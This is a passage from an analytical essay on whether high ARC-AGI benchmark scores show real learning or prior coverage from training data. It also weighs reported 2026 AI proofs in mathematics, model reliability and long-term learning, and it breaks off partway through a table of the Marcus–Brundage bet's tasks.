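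Notes like these are relevant to Chollet's 2019 argument, since building a small set of rules for one unfamiliar problem is close to what he thought deep learning couldn't do. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra was trained on similar games, so it isn't clear whether it learned to build such sets of rules in general or only for games like these.

### What the rise says about ceilings

ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 beat it. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about eleven months, from its release to Gemini 3 Deep Think's score of 84.6%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months. In an April paper, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-3 the only test of its kind that AI hadn't yet mastered, and attributed the low scores partly to weaknesses in how models explore, revise their ideas and plan. Those weaknesses were real, but they weren't lasting limits of the methods.

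Designers of new benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail, which is one reason to discount a low score on them. ARC Prize does this openly, because it wants to measure what people can do and AI can't. A score near zero at launch is therefore almost guaranteed, whether models are months or decades from success.

The launch scores also depended on the harness. With Fox's harness, one of the models that scored below 1% could already play at least one of the public games nearly as efficiently as people. That should have made observers less confident that the models were close to their limits.

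The high scores are also limited evidence. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalisation but doesn't claim the model is AGI. The games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite goal, unlike most real situations. None of the results are for base models, so they aren't evidence about pretraining alone.

A low score is good evidence of a ceiling only if it stays low while developers improve their models and outsiders try different general-purpose harnesses. Base models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 came closest to meeting this standard, because they hardly changed in five years of scaling, but Greenblatt got a far higher score from GPT-4o by having it write programs. ARC-AGI-3 scores stayed near zero for less than four months.

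## Whether high ARC scores show learning or prior coverage

A high ARC score could reflect skill acquisition, which means becoming able to do a task that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. It could also reflect knowledge coverage, which means that the training data already included many similar tasks. Sceptics suggest that coverage may explain the high scores on all three ARC tests and may have left the models little to learn. The dispute is mostly about reasoning models, because base models score too low on ARC for anyone to suspect prior coverage.

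### How practice can replace learning

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could use the public puzzles to prepare a model for the secret ones:

1. The model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones. For example, it might change the L-shape puzzle so that each missing corner takes the colour of the nearest object.
2. The model tries to solve each new puzzle, writing out its reasoning.
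3. Software checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to right answers, then starts again with the improved model.

This loop can produce millions of puzzles. A person who took 30 seconds per puzzle would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work, to solve one million. A model trained this way hasn't seen the secret puzzles, but it may have solved puzzles similar to many of them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about school mathematics. A model that has seen three questions of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000, it can answer the next one from something like muscle memory.

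How much a developer can cover this way depends on how long the rules are. With 100 building blocks, a million three-step rules are possible, but ten billion five-step rules are. Millions of practice puzzles could therefore cover nearly all the three-step rules but almost none of the five-step ones. This may partly explain why scores fell so sharply when ARC-AGI-2 introduced puzzles that combine several rules.

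Vahdati and colleagues instead attribute that fall to weak compositional reasoning "rather than overfitting", because the systems had earned their scores on held-out puzzles. But a held-out set rules out only memorised answers, not dense practice on similar puzzles, which would help with held-out ones too.

More practice puzzles don't always help, as Nguyen and Trinh found with their synthetic tasks. But their model had already trained on a large synthetic set, so the extra tasks may have covered little that was new.

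### The colour code

Models receive ARC grids as rows of digits that each stand for a colour. ARC Prize's prompt doesn't name the test or explain the colours. Yet Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" while working on a puzzle, and both colours are correct. A model that guessed from a list of ten colour names would get both right about once in 90 tries.

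This is strong evidence that Deep Think had learned about ARC in training and recognised the format. It doesn't show that Google generated practice puzzles, because the public puzzles and much discussion of them have been online for years, and ordinary pretraining would include some of it. It also doesn't show that the knowledge helped much, since someone who had read about ARC might know the colours and still have to work out every rule.

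ARC Prize believes that models are overfitting to the first two tests, but it can't tell whether companies intended this. It also says it doesn't know how much the overfitting raises scores.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model's explanation of its answer can help show whether the model found the rule or a shortcut. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". People once did far better than AI on these puzzles, scoring 91% to GPT-4's 25% in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

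Beger's team gave three reasoning models 480 ConceptARC tests and asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. The researchers classified each rule as the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the examples, or a wrong one. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 found it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Colour numbers are arbitrary labels that a person looking at a coloured picture wouldn't see.

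The models in this table could run Python code, and the people saw images:

| Solver | Right grids, text input | Right grids, image input | Share of right grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% (text) |
| People | – | 73% | about 7% (images) |

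With text, o3's accuracy would fall from 75.6% to at most 55% if a correct grid counted only when o3 also stated the intended rule. With images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40% of the tests but produced the right grid on only 29%, and Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so some of their failures were visual. Accuracy alone therefore overstated their ability at abstraction with text and understated it with images.

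The comparison with people has several weaknesses. Nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would use numerical shortcuts too. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers, and had no rules for their wrong ones. The models were also inconsistent. When the team ran 48 of the tests three times, a model's rule received the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases. All three models are now well over a year old.

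A model that uses a shortcut may still have learned from the examples. A rule that fits all of them is a legitimate inference, even if ARC's designers prefer a different rule. The shortcut becomes a problem when it gives the wrong output for the next grid.

#### Replacing the digits

In an appendix, Beger and colleagues tested whether models depend on ARC's usual format by replacing each digit in the public puzzles with an arbitrary symbol, such as @ for 3 and # for 4. GPT-5.2's score, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Because the rules were the same, the researchers concluded that the model had overfitted to the digits.

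This comes closest to measuring the effect that ARC Prize couldn't quantify. Familiar digits accounted for up to 18% of the model's ARC-AGI-1 score and 34% of its ARC-AGI-2 score. The true effect could be smaller, because a row of punctuation marks causes language models other problems. For instance, the software that splits text into tokens may group several symbols together, which makes cells harder to count.

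The model kept most of its score when the digits were swapped for other symbols, so it wasn't just recognising strings of digits. But a model trained on a million puzzles might already have learned the types of rule, and changing the symbols wouldn't remove that familiarity.

### New puzzles and more demanding tests

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that makes new puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to apply to them. They used it to make 1,600 ConceptARC-style puzzles and checked each one by hand. Eight open-weight reasoning models averaged 31% on the new puzzles and 54% on the original ones, which have been public since 2023.

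Contamination may explain some of the gap, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the original answers were usually separate bars, whereas the new ones were stripes drawn over the input grid. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets, so contamination doesn't seem to have helped some of them much more than others.

Each new puzzle came with three examples and ten test grids, enough to show how reliably a model applied its rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Unsolvable puzzles can't explain most of these failures, because the models between them solved all ten grids in 69% of puzzles. An ordinary ARC puzzle has only one or two test grids, so a model can get full credit for a rule that would fail on further grids.

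Mondorf's team also examined the models' internal states and found evidence of something more general than shortcuts. After a network reads a puzzle's examples, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and the researchers measured how close these lists were for different puzzles. In Qwen3.5-27B, two puzzles that required the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, had closer internal states than two that required different actions in 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 71.6%.

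The model therefore seems to represent "recolour" as an operation that applies to many different-looking puzzles. The researchers caution that they haven't shown the model uses this representation when it solves a puzzle. Mass practice might also produce a store of general operations, so the finding is stronger evidence against crude memorisation than against coverage.

#### Five ways to use a rule

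Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than complete a grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five other uses:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** decide which of five input-output pairs follow the rule.
- **Generation:** make up a new example.
- **Editing:** repair an example that breaks the rule.
- **Inversion:** given an output, find an input that would produce it.

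GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid on 84% to 89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, and two Chinese models did somewhat worse. But the five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. On 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote from scratch, the models passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

Those last figures are hard to interpret. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each of five tests would have only a 33% chance of passing them all. On the new puzzles, the models did much better at inversion (29% to 71%) than at writing a program (6% to 25%). The researchers also mostly used low reasoning settings to save money. Most importantly, no group of people took the five tests, so we don't know how far the models fall short of people. The researchers checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could complete the grid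 for each new puzzle, and they estimate that these puzzles are harder than ARC-AGI-1's.

Beger and colleagues also found that models often gave wrong answers about a rule they had correctly written as a program elsewhere. Each question came in a fresh session, so the model no longer had its program and had to work out the rule again. Beger and colleagues call the contradiction a sign of hollow understanding, but the model may have worked out the rule correctly in one session and not in the other. The result does show that writing a correct program once doesn't mean a model has reliably acquired the rule.

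### What ARC-AGI-3 can add

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to limit prior coverage, keeping most of the games hidden and making them deliberately different from the public ones. But *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a developer could still train a model on large numbers of synthetic lookalike games. A developer can also build preparation into the harness. ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could into one harness, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

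Finishing a level isn't proof of learning either. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which a model sometimes finished an early level without learning anything that helped with later ones. In other cases, it noticed what a move did but didn't work out the general rule, or mistook the game for one it already knew.

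Both of those models scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra finished nearly every level, and later levels depend on what the player learned in earlier ones, so it can't have made these mistakes often. Its results are better evidence of learning during the test than any score on the grid puzzles, but they don't show whether the games resembled others it had trained on.

A player's beliefs during a game could help show whether a high score reflects learning or prior coverage. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) uses recordings of people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 games, and represents a player's beliefs as a list of mechanisms, each with a condition and an effect, such as "if I press this key, the block moves left". If a model repeatedly assumed the right mechanism before seeing any evidence for it, that would suggest prior coverage, whereas trying a wrong mechanism first and then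 correcting it would suggest learning.

### What very small systems can do

Data efficiency is a separate test, because a system that does well after very little training can't owe its score to practice on millions of puzzles. Several tiny systems have reached respectable ARC scores without pretraining on text, though most of them had more practice on ARC than the lack of pretraining might suggest.

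The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model. It keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers, and in each of up to 16 rounds it updates the scratchpad several times, then uses it to revise the answer. Chollet and colleagues report scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that researchers train such networks on 1,000 rotated, reflected and recoloured variants of each puzzle. The training data also includes the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the test grids. For each puzzle, the network learns an embedding, a list of numbers that has to capture the rule. At test time, it receives the test grid and this embedding instead of the examples.

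Vakde argues that calling TRM a 7-million-parameter model is misleading because its embeddings add over 100 million trained parameters and make it more like a lookup table. Training a TRM also takes a fair amount of compute. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), Ronan McGovern pretrained one on 1,280 public puzzles for 48 hours on four high-end chips, and it scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set.

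CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a purer case of learning without prior coverage. The network has 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. Training searches for the shortest description from which the network can reproduce the puzzle's grids. A simple rule makes a short description possible, so a network that finds one will often fill in the missing grid correctly. Because CompressARC trains on no other puzzles, its score can't come from coverage in the usual sense, although its designers did build in assumptions about grids.

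Vakde's small Transformer reached 44% for 67 cents, but its score fell to 20% when Vakde trained it on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does. More than half of the 44% therefore depended on what the model had learned from other puzzles.

Nicky Case and Nora Danger's program searcher, AlexNot, goes further and uses no neural network. It keeps and varies the programs that compress the examples best, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It needs about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger also adapted the approach to recover scientific equations from noisy data, so it isn't limited to coloured grids. They don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

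| System | Practice on other puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | 20% | 4% |
| AlexNot | None, but hand-written knowledge | – | 13.3% |
| Vakde's Transformer | Public puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | Public puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Simplified TRM | Public puzzles | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| URM, a larger relative of TRM | Public puzzles | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The last two rows come from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). URM had one attempt per puzzle, and the simplified TRM had two.

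None of these systems comes close to the best scores, so their results don't show that scale is unnecessary. Scale helped even within this group. URM has twice as many network blocks as the simplified TRM and trained for twice as long, and Vakde lists doubling the number of layers among the biggest improvements.

A system can solve a fair share of ARC puzzles without general intelligence. CompressARC, for example, can do nothing except the puzzle it is working on. An ARC-AGI-1 score of 20%, or even 50%, is therefore weak evidence of general ability, whether the system is small or large.

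The small networks' scores also fall much more when the puzzles get harder. TRM and Vakde's model lose more than 80% of their score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 26%, falling from 93.0% to 68.8%, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Large models clearly have an advantage, which might be a better ability to combine rules or practice on puzzles like ARC-AGI-2's. Vakde suspects it is practice, because good scores on ARC-AGI-1 didn't carry over when ARC-AGI-2 first appeared.

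### How much practice people and models get

Language models train on far more words than people encounter. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would encounter about 330 million in 30 years. Chinchilla trained on roughly a trillion words, about 3,000 times as many, and newer models have generally trained on more.

For a test about shapes and colours, however, visual input may be a better measure of experience than words. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a language model gets from text. Practice on similar tasks matters more for this dispute. ARC Prize's human testers had no special training for the puzzles, whereas a model may have solved millions of similar ones.

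ARC-AGI-3's scoring counts moves during the test but not practice before it. Suppose two models each finish a game in 50 moves, but one has never played anything similar and the other has practised on 10,000 similar games. They would get the same score, although by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. A model that uses fewer moves than people do has learned the game from less interaction, but not necessarily from less experience overall.

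Defenders of current methods reply that people also learn quickly by drawing on broad prior knowledge. An adult who learns a new board game in ten minutes has usually played many others, and understands turns, scores and blocking an opponent before reading the rules. They argue that a model that has practised on millions of puzzles is like an experienced player, and that it would be odd to penalise it for that experience.

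ARC Prize thinks the comparison fails, because human reasoning "is not bound to knowledge". This seems too strong. A doctor can reason about a patient's symptoms in ways that an equally clever lawyer can't, mostly because the doctor knows more medicine. A more defensible claim is that people need less knowledge of a field than AI models do before they can start reasoning in it. Vakde isn't sure that general reasoning exists, and suggests that humans may be specialised too.

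The defenders also have some experimental support. Raventós and colleagues found that a network learned a general method once its training was varied enough. Practice on a wide range of puzzles might likewise teach a model how to learn, rather than let it succeed without learning. The dispute depends on whether practice on some kinds of puzzle helps a model with kinds it hasn't practised.

### An experiment to separate learning from coverage

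Researchers could test whether high ARC scores show learning or prior coverage by changing how much ARC-like practice a model gets while keeping everything else the same. They would give three copies of one base model the same amount of reasoning training. The first copy would train only on mathematics and programming. The second would train on 10,000 ARC-like puzzles in place of some of that material, and the third would train on a million.

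The researchers would then test all three copies on a concept missing from the training puzzles, such as putting objects in order. Mondorf's generator could supply both the training and test puzzles, though the researchers would have to remove any training puzzles that happen to involve ordering. They would replace the digits with arbitrary symbols and count how many examples each copy needed before it solved ten new grids in a row. People would do the same puzzles for comparison.

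If the first copy needed about as few examples as people do, that would be strong evidence that reasoning training produces a general ability to learn. If the third copy did well on the concepts it had practised but did no better than the first copy on ordering, its ARC skill would come mostly from prior coverage. If the third copy also learned ordering faster than the first copy, the defenders would be right that practice can teach a model to learn.

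*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) provides some of the groundwork. It separately varies the amount of general ARC training and the amount of training on each test puzzle, using two small networks that reset after every puzzle. A mid-sized open model would be enough for the larger experiment, because the experiment compares copies of the same model with one another.

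## Whether the ability extends beyond puzzles

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, solved the Navier–Stokes problem and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. All three successes came in a verifiable domain, since computers can check proofs. There is less evidence about work that no program can grade, and it is more mixed. Most of the evidence in both areas comes from reasoning models, usually inside a harness, though some older continual-learning experiments used base models.

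### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It places the important zeros of a certain function on a single line, which would limit how far the count of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is 38,263 too high. The hypothesis implies an error of at most about 1.1 million at that size, and similar limits for numbers far too large to check by counting.

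Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude, building on earlier human work, had raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proved to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude.

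Alpöge started with two ideas, one of them new, that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier problem related to the hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

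Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero "ten times over". Claude suggested imitating this with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over primes up to X, it proposed a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

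Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the code proves the standard statement. There is still no version a person could comfortably read. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page guide written with AI help, reduces the result to thirteen simpler-looking statements but doesn't yet prove them.

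It is too early to say how new the proof's ideas are. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the proof uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Two days after the release, Marcus wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that he had heard of no new techniques, though hardly anyone had had time to look for them. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf. When a reader objected that this left out Alpöge's own part, Persiflage agreed and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement.

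Experts have had more time to examine the quasi-Riemann proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it needed none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether speeds in a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's September proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

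Mathematicians had already done much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build such flows in layers. As Tao (2026) explains it, a broad, slow flow amplifies a small, fine ripple until the ripple takes over, and the process repeats with a finer ripple. The force in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was not quite smooth, but Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, made it smooth for several related equations. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denies all such allegations. The dispute makes it hard to say how much of OpenAI's strategy its agents found on their own.

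In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again relying heavily on AI, proved that the breakdown can happen without any outside force. Tao says experts had expected that their strategy might work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and estimates then show that an exact solution lies nearby. If each stage is half the size of the one before, the equations imply that its flow is twice as fast and that it lasts a quarter as long. The stages then last 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 4/3, so the speed can double infinitely often in a finite time. AI seems to have helped most with carrying out the plan, which was the hard part.

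### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem has n statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find a setting that meets every condition, or to show that there isn't one. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least c^n steps in the worst case, for some c above 1. If c were 1.3, each additional 100 statements would multiply the minimum number of steps by about 250 billion.

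In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. They found methods for solving 3-SAT with n variables that, for every c above 1, take less than c^n time once n is large enough. The methods may well be useless in practice, since n can have to be enormous before this holds. But many results about which problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and they have lost that support. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

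The 3-SAT result is the most informative of the three for the dispute about current methods. Nobody guided Claude to the core of the algorithm, whereas Marcus thinks, perhaps rightly, that AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. Claude also could not have picked up the answer from the literature, where researchers routinely assumed the opposite. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that the main idea was fairly compact and that people had missed it for decades.

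### What the proofs do to the claim about innovation

In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well within the realm of science fiction". It expressed a similar view when it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

Another forecast in the December post has held up much better. It was that a task can be reliably automated, without new science, if the model's knowledge covers the field and the task gives feedback that a computer can verify. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. Marcus points out that Lean comes with a library of more than two million lines of mathematics, built by hundreds if not thousands of people over several years. Medicine and business have no comparable library.

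ARC Prize could defend the "science fiction" remark on grounds of efficiency, since OpenAI used some 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, which most people wouldn't call efficient adaptation. It could also say that even a very hard proof answers a question somebody else asked, whereas a paradigm shift changes the questions. The 3-SAT result somewhat weakens this second defence. The models didn't choose the problem, but the result removed an assumption that a whole field had been building on, so its effect on the field is much the same as that of a paradigm shift.

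Mathematicians don't draw a sharp line between new ideas and new combinations. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes a March interview in which Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. A surprising synthesis of known ideas could be such a connection. Calling the proofs "recombination" therefore doesn't make them minor, and much celebrated human work fits the same description.

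The remark was badly wrong about timing if it referred to major discoveries of any kind. If it referred to new frameworks that other researchers adopt and build on, we can't judge it until people have digested the proofs. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people understanding to count as one. That is a reasonable view about the purpose of mathematics, but it has little bearing on what the models can do, because a model that finds a valid argument has solved the problem whether or not anyone else can follow it.

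### Does it carry over to ordinary work?

Two people have compared these results to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to make opposite points. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (recounted in De Toffoli and Duede's *After Math*, 2026), meaning that mathematics had reached a turning point. Marcus used the comparison to mean a brute-force success that wouldn't generalise to much else.

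The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the ability to generalise a long way. In a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argued that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because nobody can definitely test a wedding plan before the wedding. The disagreement is largely about how much valuable work can be tested as definitely as a proof.

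Computer use is somewhere in between. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra is better and faster, but it still fails more than a quarter of the tasks, so someone needs to check its work. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to Astra and used over 20 billion tokens on practical jobs. It concluded that Astra belongs to a new class of fully capable AI engineers. However, the trial had no control group, and software engineering is one of the easiest kinds of work for a computer to check.

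For other professions, researchers have to ask people to judge the work, and the results depend heavily on which tasks they choose. In OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. By that December, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the person in about 71% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, used 240 complete projects from freelance websites, and the best AI agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files. Many of the freelance projects took people days and involved video, sound, or 3D design.

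Both figures are about a year old, a long time at the current pace, and today's models would surely do better. Still, the gap between them shows that two serious attempts to measure paid work, a few months apart, could support almost opposite conclusions. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a near-tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because the index only combines benchmark scores.

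### Reliability

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of each question.

This drop suggests that the models can answer nearly all of these questions but sometimes fail to. If they always failed the same 3% of questions, their score would stay at 97% however many times each question was repeated. The result looks more like an independent 3% chance of error on each try, which would produce five correct answers in a row only 86% of the time.

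Occasional errors matter little in mathematics, where Lean rejects a bad step and the model tries again, but they matter a great deal in a long job without a checker. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices a mistake, will finish a 100-step job without error about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. The exam's questions were chosen to be troublesome, so 97% is not a fair estimate for ordinary steps, and models catch some of their own errors. Compounding errors still help explain how the same model can produce a famous proof and be a frustrating assistant.

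Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This fits the ConceptARC experiments, in which models often stated the right rule for a picture and then drew the wrong grid. It also gives some support to LeCun's view that language models are weakest at dealing with the physical world.

### Learning over weeks

Patel complained that models don't get better at a job as they do it. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle whether he is right, because a game is over within hours. Experiments that last for weeks are rare.

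The best-known one is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop lost money. A customer asked why Claude gave Anthropic employees a discount when they were nearly all of its customers. Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days, even though it had a tool for keeping notes.

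The shop did much better in a second phase later that year, but by then Anthropic had switched to newer models, added better tools for tracking stock and customers, and made Claude follow set procedures. Most of the improvement seems to have come from these changes, and little from the model's own experience. Continual learning is hard to judge in general because companies release new models so often that customers see their AI system improve at a job even if no single model learns from doing it.

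*Vending-Bench* (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, 2025) tested models in a simulated version of the same business and found that they sometimes misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up, so a longer context window alone would not have prevented them.

Notes do help with narrower tasks. ArcMemo, a runner-up in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, is a system that writes down general ideas from puzzles it has solved and looks them up when working on new ones. It raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from about 55% to 59% without changing the model's weights. The gain is small, but the notes did carry over from one puzzle to another, which is what Patel's saxophone students would need.

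Changing the weights has produced larger gains but a worse side effect. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a small model read a passage, write its own notes, train on them, and then answer questions without seeing the passage. The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47% after training on its notes as well. But when it trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Charlie O'Neill described the same problem in larger models.

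All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become much better at keeping useful notes, as Astra's shorthand for game mechanics suggests. It is still unclear whether that is enough to make a model better at a job after six months than after one week. A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving a fixed model the same job for half a year and not letting anyone upgrade its tools.

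### The next tests

#### ARC-AGI-4

ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test for invention, which is hard to score. Software can mark an ARC grid because the test's designers know the answer beforehand, but reproducing an idea they already had would show little invention. They could instead set a goal and accept any solution that reaches it, as in mathematics. The test would then again provide verifiable feedback, and developers could train models on thousands of similar problems. Keeping the tasks hidden would help, as it did with ARC-AGI-3, but that test stayed difficult for only months.

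#### The 1911 proposal

*'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The answer would be partly checkable because astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and a correct theory would produce that number.

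A failure would be hard to interpret, because the text that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what today's models train on, and the model might simply be too weak. A success could be suspicious too, because a single modern preface or footnote in a scanned book, or a researcher's choice of prompts, could give the answer away. By 1911 Einstein had also published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A determined skeptic could therefore call a success a recombination of known ideas, though the same could be said of Einstein's own work.

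#### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Task, in brief | Could a computer check it? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | No |
| Do the same with a new novel | No |
| Write engaging short biographies with nothing made up | Only the facts |
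| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Yes |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Only the citations |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | In part |
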